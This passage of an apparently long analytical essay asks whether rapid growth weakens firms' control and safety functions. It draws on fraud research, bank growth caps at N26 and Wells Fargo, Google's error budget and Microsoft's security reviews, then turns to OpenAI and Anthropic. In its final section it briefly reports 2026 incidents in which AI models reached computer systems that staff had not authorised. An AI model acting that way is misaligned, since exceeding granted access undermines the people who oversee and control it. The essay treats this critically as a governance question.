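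Board control, ownership and other governance features had 5.6 times the explanatory power for detected fraud of the founders' age, sex, education and experience. The link between founder control of the board and fraud held even when the researchers compared each company with itself at different times, so it does not simply reflect dishonest founders who insist on controlling their boards. However, the study did not measure founders' honesty or carefulness, which age and education do not reveal. Governance and personal traits together also explained little, since most companies with founder-controlled boards had no detected fraud.

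The valuation result may also be related to growth, because investors usually expect a company to grow if it is worth a great deal compared with the money it has raised. Dyck and colleagues think that pressure to meet such expectations encourages fraud. This fits the earlier argument that executives have more reason to overrule objections when the firm's value depends on growth. There are other explanations, since highly valued companies are more attractive targets for lawsuits and a fraud that has just begun may already have raised the valuation. Still, expected growth could be more dangerous than growth itself, because investors competing to fund a promising company may let its founders keep control of the board, leaving anyone who objects with nobody above the founders to turn to.

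### Firms that attract attention

All these studies count only problems that somebody found. Suppose 5% of firms have a serious control failure, whether or not they are growing fast, and regulators examine half of the fast-growing firms but only a tenth of the others. Regulators would then penalise 2.5% of fast-growing firms and 0.5% of the rest. Fast-growing firms would appear five times as likely to have a serious control failure, even though the actual rate was the same in both groups.

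Regulators' impressions suffer from this problem. Dyck and colleagues quote the SEC as saying that it had repeatedly seen companies "grow at a pace that exceeds their control structure." The SEC was announcing a case against Marrone Bio Innovations, which had misstated its revenue around the time of its 2013 IPO. But the SEC mostly investigates companies it suspects of wrongdoing, so it would rarely come across one whose controls had kept pace with its growth.

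Detection also affects the accounting data. Ge and McVay found that companies with a large audit firm had about 86% higher odds of disclosing a weakness than similar companies with a small one, perhaps because large audit firms look harder. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and Kinney (2007), in *The discovery and reporting of internal control deficiencies prior to SOX-mandated audits*, found that companies reporting deficiencies had more often faced SEC action or had to correct their accounts in the past, which would have given them more reason to look for problems. Leone (2007), in *Factors related to internal control disclosure*, considered this part of their evidence less compelling than their results on complexity and organisational change. He also offered alternative explanations for their findings and those of Doyle and colleagues.

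Even tests for hidden manipulation can wrongly flag firms because they are growing fast. Researchers often look for unusual accruals, the gap between the profit a firm reports and the cash it receives. A fast-growing firm has a large gap even without manipulation, because many of its customers have not paid yet. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, in *The effects of firm growth*, showed that common versions of this test produce too many false alarms when a sample contains many high-growth firms.

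Some biases instead hide problems at growing firms. Newton and Thompson found that auditors reported less accurately on the controls of prospector-like clients. Many smaller listed companies do not need an auditor's opinion on their controls. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at 100 companies that had to correct their accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of those exempt from the auditor's check, 73% reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all companies, but the figures suggest that at some exempt companies nobody notices a weakness until the accounts turn out to be wrong.

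The better studies try to account for how fraud is detected. Dyck and colleagues predicted when a fraud started rather than when it was found, and Donelson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the frauds where the legal complaint mentioned the company's weak controls. These adjustments help, but neither team could count the frauds that nobody found. The banking study has less of this problem because unpaid loans eventually show up in a bank's accounts whether or not a regulator is looking.

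### Money pays for safety

Growth could also make a firm safer by giving it more money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates at American firms rose with debt and after losses of cash flow, and fell after gains in cash flow. They used several methods to separate the effect of money from other differences between firms. Managers evidently cut safety spending when cash is short. Ge and McVay's result on profitability also suggests that money helps, as does Doyle and colleagues' finding that firm-wide weaknesses occur mainly at poorer firms.

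This is good news only for firms whose growth brings in cash. Many start-ups spend more than they earn and depend on investors, and money from eager investors seems to raise the risk of fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that when prices for young companies in an industry were one standard deviation higher, start-ups that raised their first venture money at that time were 27% more likely to be involved in fraud later.

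Dyck and colleagues tested whether the market was the cause by using the amount of money flowing into buyout funds, which mostly buy mature companies. These flows affect the supply of venture capital but should have little to do with any particular start-up. This method gave an increase of 139%. The estimate is imprecise, and a hot market changes many things besides growth, including how carefully investors check a company and how much control they demand. Cash can pay for more reviewers, but it does not help them overrule a founder, and it may make that harder if it comes from investors competing to please the founder.

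TD Bank shows that a firm can underfund its controls even when it has plenty of money and is not growing especially fast. The bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, was the tenth largest in the United States. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over its failures to prevent money laundering and agreed to pay the US Department of Justice about $1.8 billion. According to the department, executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm," under which budgets were not supposed to rise from year to year, even as profits and risks grew. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

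The lag formula shows that a frozen budget can leave a larger share of work unchecked than hypergrowth with late hiring, even when the work grows slowly. If the work grows by 10% a year and the team does not grow at all, the team covers about 68% of the work after four years and 56% after six. A firm whose work doubles every year but whose hiring runs six months late covers 71%. TD Bank's failure was probably worse than this calculation implies, because the bank left whole categories of transactions out of its automated monitoring.

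The TD Bank case shows that the budget for controls is a separate decision from the rate of growth, and that executives under no particular pressure to expand can still badly misjudge that budget. Neither this case nor Coinbase's proves whether growth is harmful.

### How to isolate the effect of growth

Researchers can't assign growth to firms at random, so the closest natural substitute is growth that has an outside cause and is unrelated to the quality of a firm's controls. When a large competitor collapses, for example, some of the remaining firms will gain more of its customers than others for reasons such as location or language. Researchers could compare the firms that gained many customers with those that gained few, provided they had measured the controls of both beforehand. The cryptocurrency boom of 2021 brought Coinbase a great deal of growth from outside, but its controls were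 already weak, so a study that began in 2021 would have overstated the boom's effect on them.

Regulators' restrictions on growth are hard to use as another natural experiment because regulators impose them on firms whose controls are already poor. A restricted bank might still have worse controls than its rivals two years later even if the restriction helped. A fairer comparison would be between banks that barely qualified for a restriction and banks that narrowly escaped one, which would require the regulator to use some kind of score.

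A single large firm could run a cleaner test than either of these. A payments firm opening in ten countries, for example, could choose the order at random and give each country its own review team, since growth in any country would add to a shared team's work. The founder, strategy and software would be the same everywhere, so a difference between the teams in early and late countries would most likely come from the growth in their work.

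Any of these designs needs a measure that does not depend on who is looking. The firm could plant test cases, such as fake accounts that behave like those of money launderers, and count how many its reviewers catch. This measures erosion directly and is practical, since about 200 test cases before the growth and 200 after it would give the firm a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%. A study that waited for real frauds would need about 1,400 company-years in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling of the fraud rate from 1.6% to 3.2%. There are few hypergrowth firms, so studies of their disasters will probably always be too small to settle the question.

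### From loans and ledgers to technology

Most of the firms in these studies were not in hypergrowth. The median company in the IPO sample increased its revenue by 18% in the year it listed, and a bank could be in the fastest-growing quarter of banks without coming close to doubling. The estimates therefore describe mostly moderate growth, and extrapolating them linearly to hypergrowth would be risky. In the lag model, a hiring delay that does little harm at 20% growth leaves most of the work unchecked at 200% growth, so a study that found little harm at the lower rate could easily miss a serious problem at the higher one.

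The banking results probably apply best to payments firms, cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces, which can grow by being less careful about whom they let in. A bank that wants to lend more must usually accept riskier borrowers or charge lower rates, so it grows partly by taking on risk. A loan also brings in income at once, while its problems appear years later, and the same is true of a customer whom a payments app did not check properly. Bank lending is a poor comparison for a company that sells design software, which can add a million users without lowering any standard.

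Accounting is less similar to safety work than lending is. Accountants follow detailed standards, and an outside auditor checks listed companies' accounts every year. Most teams that test products for dangers have no equivalent of either, so growth could weaken them for longer before anyone objected. Firms must also disclose weaknesses in their accounting controls, which lets researchers count them but makes accounting look worse than it is. A safety team may have just as many faults that never enter any database.

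Averages across firms are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Ten small accounting errors may matter less than one large one, and accounting errors can usually be corrected, whereas a faulty medical device or a leaked database can do irreversible harm. Two groups of firms could have the same number of failures even if one group's failures did a hundred times as much damage. None of these studies measures how growth affects the size of the worst failure.

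## Safeguards that held while firms grew

A fast-growing firm needs safeguards that keep working, whether or not growth causes control failures. Most of the cases so far involve safeguards that failed, so it is hard to learn from them which safeguards last.

A safeguard has survived growth if the people who operate it still have the power to block things at the firm's larger size, and there is a record of them blocking something important to the firm. Without that record, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard works. Suppose one launch in 20 deserves a refusal. A review team that works properly would have only about an 8% chance of approving 50 launches in a row, so a perfect approval record should worry people. Minor refusals do not test the team's power, because a compliance team may reject a hundred small accounts a month and still approve a large client it should have refused.

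A firm can pass this test and still be unsafe, since other dangers may get past the same safeguard. Because firms rarely publish their refusals, failing the test does not prove that a firm's safeguards are weak. Growth limits work by keeping the firm from getting bigger, so for them the test needs to be adjusted to check whether the limit held when the firm badly wanted to grow, and whether the controls built under it held afterwards.

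### N26 and the cap on new customers

N26 is an app-based bank in Berlin, founded in 2013. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, first tried to fix the bank's controls without limiting its growth. BaFin's *N26 GmbH* (2019) required the bank to clear backlogs in its monitoring, write down its procedures and re-identify some existing customers, all by set deadlines. In May 2021, BaFin again ordered N26 to fix its monitoring and customer checks, and this time appointed a special commissioner to watch the work.

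In October 2021, BaFin limited N26 to 50,000 new customers a month and capped its mortgage-backed exposures at €500 million. BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021) attributes the bank's shortcomings in risk management to its "substantial growth," the most direct statement by any regulator in these cases that growth was to blame. BaFin could relax the limits step by step as N26 fixed its problems, after consulting the commissioner. It expected slower growth to free resources for identifying customers, monitoring transactions and reporting suspicious ones.

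N26 had been adding about 170,000 customers a month, according to Banking Dive. It had 3.7 million "revenue-relevant" customers in 2021. If every new customer had joined that group and nobody had left, that group would have grown by about 55% a year. The cap reduced that rate to 16%. In the lag model described earlier, with hiring running six months late, the slower growth would raise the share of work the control team can check from about 80% to 93%.

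The cap was expensive. Over the 32 months from the order to the end of the cap, N26 signed up perhaps 3.5 to 3.8 million fewer people than it would have at its earlier pace. It closed its American business within three months of the cap and later ended a pilot in Brazil, though it may have had other reasons for both. N26 said it spent more than €100 million over two years on compliance, infrastructure and staff. Valentin Stalf, then its chief executive, estimated the damage to the company's valuation at "billions of euros." Even so, revenue rose 27% in 2023, because a bank can earn more from the customers it already has.

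N26 improved slowly. BaFin saw "some progress" when it extended the measures but found that deficiencies remained, Retail Banker International reported. In May 2024, BaFin fined N26 €9.2 million for late reports of suspicious activity in 2022, when the cap was already in force. N26 (2024) responded that it had invested over €80 million in staff and systems since 2022. A cap on new customers does not reduce the alerts that existing customers generate, so N26 still had to work through those.

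BaFin raised N26's monthly limit on new customers to 60,000 in 2023 and removed it on June 1, 2024. It kept a monitor at the bank and reserved the right to reimpose the cap that year. N26 was soon signing up more than 200,000 customers a month, according to Finextra's *Lifting of BaFin restrictions boosts growth at N26*.

A special audit in 2024 found new weaknesses, mainly in risk management, complaint handling and the organisation of lending, according to RTÉ's *German watchdog slaps online bank N26 with sanctions and more oversight*. In December 2025 BaFin appointed another special monitor, demanded more capital and stopped N26 from issuing mortgages in the Netherlands, according to Banking Dive. By then the bank had spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls, Bloomberg Law's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025) reported.

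N26 is still dealing with these findings. Hesse (2026), in *N26 will für deutlich mehr Kunden zur Hausbank werden*, puts the number of serious deficiencies at about 40. Mike Dargan, chief executive since April 2026, receives weekly reports on the repairs. He wants N26 to double its customer base to at least 12 million by 2030. He would not say whether BaFin had eased its limits on marketing spending or whether the monitor was still at the bank.

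The cap itself passes the test because it held for more than two and a half years even though N26 wanted to grow, and BaFin was able to restrict the bank again once it was larger. N26's own controls do less well. The cap probably gave the bank time to improve its work against money laundering, but its lending and complaints departments had serious faults at about the time BaFin let it grow freely again.

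### Wells Fargo and the cap on assets

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, is relevant here because it set aggressive sales targets and was placed under a growth limit, although it was never in hypergrowth. No other growth limit has left as full a record of how much a limit costs a firm and what the firm must do to have it lifted.

In 2016 the public learned that employees chasing those targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Other scandals followed. The Federal Reserve concluded in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that Wells Fargo had put growth first without managing its main risks, and had not properly reported serious failures to its board. From February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, though it could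 keep taking deposits and making loans. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank agreed to replace four of them within the year.

Under the Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent*, the bank had to write plans acceptable to the Fed for improving board oversight and risk management, adopt and implement them, and have an independent third party review the result before the restriction could be lifted. The review was originally due by September 2018.

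The process took seven years. Levitt reports in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* that the bank and the Fed needed months just to agree on what "adopt and implement" meant. The bank also kept finding new faults. A manager at one branch, looking into a customer's complaint, found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a closet. Wells Fargo had no adequate system for making sure that staff processed deposits quickly, and it had to check thousands of other procedures for similar gaps. The executive in charge of each repair had to defend it before a panel that scored the work from 1 to 100, and had to redo some of it if the score was too low.

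Wells Fargo first expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300–400 million, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). Levitt later estimated the cost at about $36 billion over seven years, or roughly $5 billion a year, assuming the bank would otherwise have grown in line with its main competitors at its usual profit margins. Its chief executive, Charlie Scharf, gave some reason to doubt that assumption when he said that weak demand, not the cap, had held back lending, though he agreed that the cap had limited commercial deposits and the investment banking business. The bank also paid for repairs. Banking Dive put its spending on risk and control at about $2 billion a year and reported that 150 of the bank's top 220 people were new.

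The cap's hardest test came in the spring of 2020, when the government was channelling emergency loans to small businesses through banks. Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of loans before reaching the Fed's cap, and complained publicly. The Fed then made a temporary exception for these loans and left the rest of the cap in place. When the programme's first $349 billion ran out a few days later, Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million. The cap had therefore hindered emergency lending, which is strong evidence that it constrained the bank and also the best argument against it.

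The Fed removed Wells Fargo's cap in mid-2025, citing the bank's "substantial progress" (Federal Reserve, 2025), but left the rest of the order in force. It ended the whole action in March 2026, after a second outside review and a finding that the improvements were effective (Federal Reserve, 2026). Wells Fargo's *2025 Annual Report* describes thousands of new risk staff and 14 regulatory orders closed since 2019.

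Outsiders have little other evidence to judge by. David Zaring, a professor at the Wharton School, called the Fed's handling of the cap "problematically untransparent" in American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*. He also objected that good risk management is a subjective standard for such a severe penalty. The Fed lifted the cap under an administration that favoured lighter regulation, so some people will suspect that politics helped. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee responded with a letter listing other penalties against the bank, including a $35 million fine from the SEC.

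The new controls have been tested under growth only briefly. Assets rose by 11% in 2025, and trading-related assets by 50%. Scharf told shareholders that the company still had to show it could manage risk effectively as it grew.

### Why a limit differs from a promise

BaFin's dealings with N26 allow a rough comparison between ordering a bank to repair its controls and limiting its growth until it makes progress. In 2019 BaFin ordered repairs but let N26 keep growing, and two years later the bank still had deficiencies in monitoring. In October 2021 BaFin limited how fast N26 could grow until it made progress, and the bank spent heavily on repairs. The limit may not explain that spending, because BaFin also appointed a commissioner and imposed a fine in 2021, and N26 might have spent the money anyway.

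The limit should work better than a promise to repair controls, because the firm must make the repairs before it can grow again. When a firm only promises repairs, managers have to divide engineers, money and their own attention between repairs and growth, and they usually favour growth because its benefits come sooner. By Levitt's estimate, every month under the cap cost Wells Fargo about $430 million in profit, while its whole risk and control programme cost about $170 million a month. A repair that ended the cap a month earlier could therefore pay for itself several times over, whereas without the cap many managers would have seen the same repair as an expense with no return.

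The other difference is who decides on exceptions. Executives can usually find a good reason to break their own promises, and in 2020 they had a very good one because small businesses needed loans. If the cap had been voluntary, Wells Fargo would probably have dropped it that spring and might not have restored it. Because the Fed controlled the limit, the bank had to argue for an exception and got a narrow one.

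An outside limit also gives a firm an incentive to work on whatever will satisfy the regulator, whether or not it makes customers safer. The Fed's demand for outside reviews helps reduce this problem, as do limits that a regulator can verify by counting. The restrictions that Monzo and Starling breached could not be verified that way.

Limits can work faster when the required fix is small. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its plan for an orderly closure in a crisis, and the regulator barred it from making certain acquisitions and setting up new international units. The bank produced an acceptable plan within months. Writing a better plan is much easier than changing how more than 200,000 people work, so this case may have made the Fed too optimistic that the asset cap would be short.

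### Risk officers with rank

Growth limits usually follow a scandal. A firm could avoid such limits by giving its own risk staff enough authority to prevent the scandal, and some statistical evidence suggests that this works.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied large listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. They built a risk management index out of facts that the companies disclose about their chief risk officer and the board committee that oversees risk:

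- whether the company has an officer responsible for risk across the whole firm
- whether that officer is a senior executive
- whether the officer is among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the risk committee has banking experience
- whether the committee meets more often than is usual

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, combines these into one score, giving the most weight to the items that tend to occur together. The index includes pay because it is a rough sign of influence. If the chief executive earns $10 million, a risk officer earning $4 million is probably harder to ignore than one earning $400,000.

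Companies with a high score in 2006, before the financial crisis, had a smaller share of bad loans during the crisis and less "tail risk," which the researchers measured by how far a company's shares fell on its worst days of the year. The version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013 extends the data to 1995–2010. Companies with a higher score one year had lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next, other things being equal.

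Causation could run the other way. A bank that has already decided to be careful might appoint a powerful risk officer as part of that decision, and the officer would then get credit for caution that was already there. But a bank that plans to take more risk might also hire a stronger officer to manage it, in which case the figures would understate the officer's value.

To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli scored companies before the crisis, so losses in the crisis could not have affected the scores. In the longer data, they compared each year's risk with the previous year's score. They also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between companies, such as a cautious tradition. The result still held when they allowed for the possibility that past risk affects both today's risk and today's score, using a method that relies on older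 values of each.

None of these steps removes the effect of a single change that alters both the risk function and the bank's risk-taking at once. Suppose a bank appoints a cautious chief executive who promotes the risk officer and cuts back on risky loans in the same year. The data would show a stronger risk function followed by lower risk, even if the officer did nothing.

The Dodd-Frank Act allowed a better test after the crisis by requiring larger bank holding companies to have a risk committee, and the largest of these to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compares banks that had to make these appointments with banks that did not have to or had already done so. It finds no effect on risk.

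The two results can both be right. The law required the officer to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, but the chief executive could still ignore the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli had considered that banks might appoint risk managers who made no difference. A bank scores higher on their index if its risk officer is senior and well paid, which happens only if the bank chooses to take the officer seriously. The results may mean that a powerful risk officer helps, or at least is a sign of a firm that wants to be careful, while a compulsory job title adds little.

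These studies don't meet the second condition of the survival test, because none of them recorded a risk officer blocking a deal. Most of the banks were also growing far more slowly than a technology firm in hypergrowth. However, the studies compare many firms, which none of the individual cases can do.

### Auditors who check the controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the yearly checks on financial controls described earlier. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the controls, and section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine and report on them too. If the auditor finds even one material weakness at the end of the year, it must conclude publicly that the controls are not effective.

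The auditor can refuse a clean opinion, which is costly for the company, but it cannot stop the company from launching or selling anything. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins, Kinney and LaFond (2009) found that when an auditor's opinion on controls changed, the return investors demanded for holding the company's shares changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. For a company worth $1 billion, one percentage point is about $10 million a year.

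Companies tend to become subject to this safeguard as they grow, because the exemptions are mostly for small and new ones. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares do not need the auditor's report. In 2020 the SEC also exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million. "Emerging growth companies," a category Congress created in 2012 to encourage stock market listings, are exempt for up to five years after they list. They lose the exemption early if their revenue passes about $1.2 billion or their publicly held shares reach $700 million in value.

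Section 404(b) does not apply to private companies, so a start-up can go through its fastest growth without an outside auditor giving an opinion on its controls. Zenefits, for example, was never subject to the requirement. A very successful company loses its exemption soon after it lists, but by then it may have tripled in size several times.

Auditors seem to uncover weaknesses that companies miss. Bedard and Graham (2011) found that auditors had detected about three quarters of the deficiencies that companies had not repaired by the end of the year. Auditors also often judged a deficiency more serious than the company had.

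The evidence on repairs is more indirect. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) studied small companies exempt from the auditor's check and estimated how many had weaknesses they did not disclose. They calculated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that failing to repair hidden weaknesses cost them $719 million in future earnings. Share prices were also slow to reflect the problems. The totals are uncertain because the estimate of hidden weaknesses comes from a statistical model, but the logic is sensible, since a company rarely repairs a fault it has not found or will not admit to. The GAO figures on companies that had to correct their accounts are consistent with this.

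Kinney and Shepardson (2011) found that small companies began disclosing many more control weaknesses once managers had to assess their own controls, even without an auditor's opinion on them. For a small company, the managers' assessment plus an ordinary audit of the accounts may provide much of the benefit of an auditor's opinion on controls at a lower price.

Section 404(b) does well on the first part of the survival test because the auditor's power does not shrink as its client grows. It only partly passes the second because an auditor's refusal to give a clean opinion, though public and expensive, applies only to the accounts, and a company with an adverse opinion can carry on as before.

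### Google's error budget

Few technology firms have anyone outside the company who can block a launch. Some have created internal rules that can do so, and Google's error budget is probably the best known.

In 2003, a year in which its revenue more than tripled, Google set up its first site reliability team, a group of engineers responsible for keeping its services running. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a book by Google staff, describes the conflict such teams face. Product developers want to release changes quickly, but most outages follow a change, so reliability engineers have a reason to resist every release. The two sides can argue indefinitely about whether a given release is too risky.

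The error budget replaces that argument with a number agreed in advance. Managers set a target for how reliable the service should be, and the budget is whatever failure the target allows:

error budget = (1 − target) × time

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so an availability target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Developers can release what they like until they have used up this budget. After that, they can release only urgent repairs until the service is back within its target.

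Suppose a release on day 5 takes the service down for 30 minutes and another on day 12 takes it down for 15. The total of 45 minutes is over the budget, so releases stop on day 12. If the company counts failures over the previous 30 days, the first outage drops out of the count on day 35 and releases can resume. The developers have been unable to release for 23 days, which gives them their own reason to test more carefully. This is better than relying on another team to persuade them.

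| Target | Failure allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 432 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |

The rule deals with two of the problems described earlier. Reviewers no longer have to prove that a particular launch is dangerous, because whether it goes ahead depends on the number of failures already recorded. The rule also requires few extra staff as a service grows, since software counts the failures. A target of 99.9% allows a service with 10 million requests a month to fail 10,000 of them. The same target works for a billion requests, but it then allows a million failures. If growth makes failures more harmful, the company needs to tighten the target, but the rule does not require it to do so.

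The budget works only for harm that shows up quickly and that software can count. A leaked database uses up none of the allowed minutes of downtime, and an app that lets in money launderers may still be available 100% of the time.

Executives can also get around the rule by loosening the target. Moving it from 99.9% to 99.5% raises the monthly downtime allowance from 43 minutes to 216. The sample policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook*, a 2018 sequel, sends disagreements about the budget to the chief technology officer, so an exception at least requires a senior person to make a visible decision.

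Google has grown enormously while using the error budget, which suggests that the system is compatible with growth. But almost all the evidence that it has stopped anything expensive comes from Google, whose books explain the rule much more fully than they document particular launches it delayed. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the error budget passes the survival test.

### Microsoft's halt and the sign-off that followed

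In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through computers running Microsoft software. In January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, told all staff that security should come before new features. Microsoft then stopped most Windows development so its engineers could take security training and search the existing code for flaws.

Gates later told customers that the halt affected more than 8,500 engineers. Microsoft had planned for about a month, but the work took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. But Microsoft's revenue was growing by only about 12% that year, far below hypergrowth.

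Halting development every year would be hard, so Microsoft made security work part of its routine. From 2004 it required most products that connected to the internet or handled sensitive data to follow its Security Development Lifecycle. Teams had to consider how an attacker might use each part of a product, scan the code with approved tools and pass a final security review by a central team before release. Because this team was outside the product group, the people with a deadline to meet did not decide whether the product was ready.

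Lipner and Howard, who helped create the process at Microsoft, reported in 2005 that Windows Server 2003 needed 24 serious security bulletins in a period after its release, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. The comparison is encouraging, but it is Microsoft's own, and the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look. The review also missed some important flaws, including one in Windows Server 2003 and older versions that the Blaster worm exploited in August 2003.

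Microsoft's long-term record is worse. In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that the company had drifted away from Gates's 2002 message.

The hackers had used a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired. The company had been replacing such keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage, and it had no automated process ready to take over. An outage is visible within minutes, while an old key does no harm until somebody steals it. Error budgets have the same weakness, because a firm that measures one kind of failure closely may reduce it by accepting more of another kind that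 nobody is counting.

Microsoft's security gate therefore passed the test in 2002 but does not clearly pass it today. The final review was designed for software that a company ships every few years, but Microsoft had moved to cloud services that it runs itself and changes constantly. The reviewers may have kept all their formal powers while a growing share of the danger arose outside what they reviewed. After the board's report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security first, in terms much like Gates's, which he would not have needed to do if the routine had held.

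### Who can switch them off, and what they cost

| Safeguard | Who can weaken it or switch it off | Main cost to the firm | Evidence of a costly block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth limit | The regulator | Lost growth: perhaps 3.5 million sign-ups or more at N26, about $36 billion in profit at Wells Fargo | Strong, from regulators and the press |
| Senior risk officer | The chief executive and the board | A high salary and the profit from deals refused | None for individual decisions, only averages across banks |
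| Auditor's opinion on controls | Congress and the SEC, or the firm itself by staying private | Audit fees, and dearer capital after a bad opinion | Public opinions, but they cover only the accounts |
| Error budget | Whoever sets the target or grants exceptions | Delayed launches | Mostly Google's own account |
| Security sign-off | Senior executives | Training, reviews and delays; over $100 million in 2002 | One clear halt, with the cost as Microsoft reported it |

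The safeguards that executives cannot switch off have the best evidence behind them. This is partly because regulators publish their orders while firms do not publish their refusals to launch, so the difference in evidence probably exaggerates the difference in quality. Outside authority is also preferable because the executives who could waive an internal safeguard have the most to gain from the launch.

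Growth limits imposed by regulators come late. BaFin capped N26 more than two years after it first ordered repairs, and the Fed acted against Wells Fargo more than a year after the scandal broke. An internal gate can stop a dangerous product before anyone uses it. Growth limits are also blunt. N26 probably had to forgo millions of ordinary customers to reduce the number of criminals it might miss, whereas an error budget does not restrict a firm while its service is working well.

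A firm can make an internal gate harder to disable without waiting for a regulator. It can set the standard before a particular launch is under review, require the board to approve any exception, and tell an outsider whenever it grants one. These steps add little burden beyond the delays the gate would cause anyway. Executives could still override a refusal, but someone they do not employ would know about it.

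## Growth and safety functions at AI companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have grown faster than almost any firm described so far. In 2026 both had incidents in which AI models reached computer systems that staff had not authorised them to enter. Growth is only one possible reason. Both companies also face fierce competition, spent the year preparing to sell shares to the public, and build a technology that nobody fully knows how to control.

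### How fast OpenAI and Anthropic have grown

Anthropic published its accounts on October 26, 2026, in the prospectus (S-1) for its stock market listing. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the $1.2 billion of a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this a poor quarter by Anthropic's standards, though at that pace revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

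Most earlier figures are run rates, which multiply the latest month's revenue by 12. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's run rate at $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion that December, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by late May 2026. A fast-growing company's run rate at the end of a year is higher than its revenue for that year. *Private Company Research Note* estimates Anthropic's actual 2025 revenue at about $4.5 billion, half its run rate that December. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025.

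Staff numbers have grown more slowly than revenue, but still fast enough to remake both companies every two years.

| Date | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| 2024 | about 1,000 (May) | about 950 (November) |
| 2025 | about 3,000 (mid-year) | about 1,100 |
| 2026 | about 7,800 (mid-year) | 5,300 (end of September) |

*The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) gives the 2023 figures, and *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) gives OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's 2026 figure is less certain because it comes from a recruitment blog, *Working at OpenAI* (Mitchell). Anthropic's latest figure comes from Nolan, and the two before it come from Contrary Research. Contrary Research also says that Anthropic deliberately slowed its hiring in late 2024 to protect quality, as Edith Penrose's theory would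 recommend. If so, the slowdown did not last, and the company's staff has since grown about 2.6-fold a year.

At least 82% of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined within the previous 22 months, and at least 87% of OpenAI's had joined since May 2024. Both figures are minimums, calculated as if nobody had left.

None of these headcounts separates safety staff from other employees, so they cannot show whether safety teams grew in step with their companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the few available figures. He told Fortune (2024) that resignations had cut the group working on the dangers of human-level AI from about 30 people to about 16. OpenAI was hiring quickly at the time. But Kokotajlo counted only one kind of safety researcher. Radom's *A Former Engineer Shares Insights Into the Work Culture at OpenAI* recounts that Calvin French-Owen, an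 engineer who left in 2025, found more practical safety work there than outsiders assume, on matters such as hate speech and political manipulation.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Growth, competition, a coming listing and the difficulty of the technology would each leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Where and when we would expect failures |
|---|---|
| Growth | At companies growing fast, soon after a jump in staff or activity |
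| Competition | At every company in the race, even slow-growing ones, and mostly around launches |
| A listing | At companies about to sell shares, and rarely before they start preparing |
| Difficult technology | At any company with capable models, even one that is in no hurry |

OpenAI and Anthropic were exposed to all four in 2026, so neither company's record is enough to separate the effects of each completely. The timing and details of each failure still give some clues.

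### Testing time and unwatched work

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI responded that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

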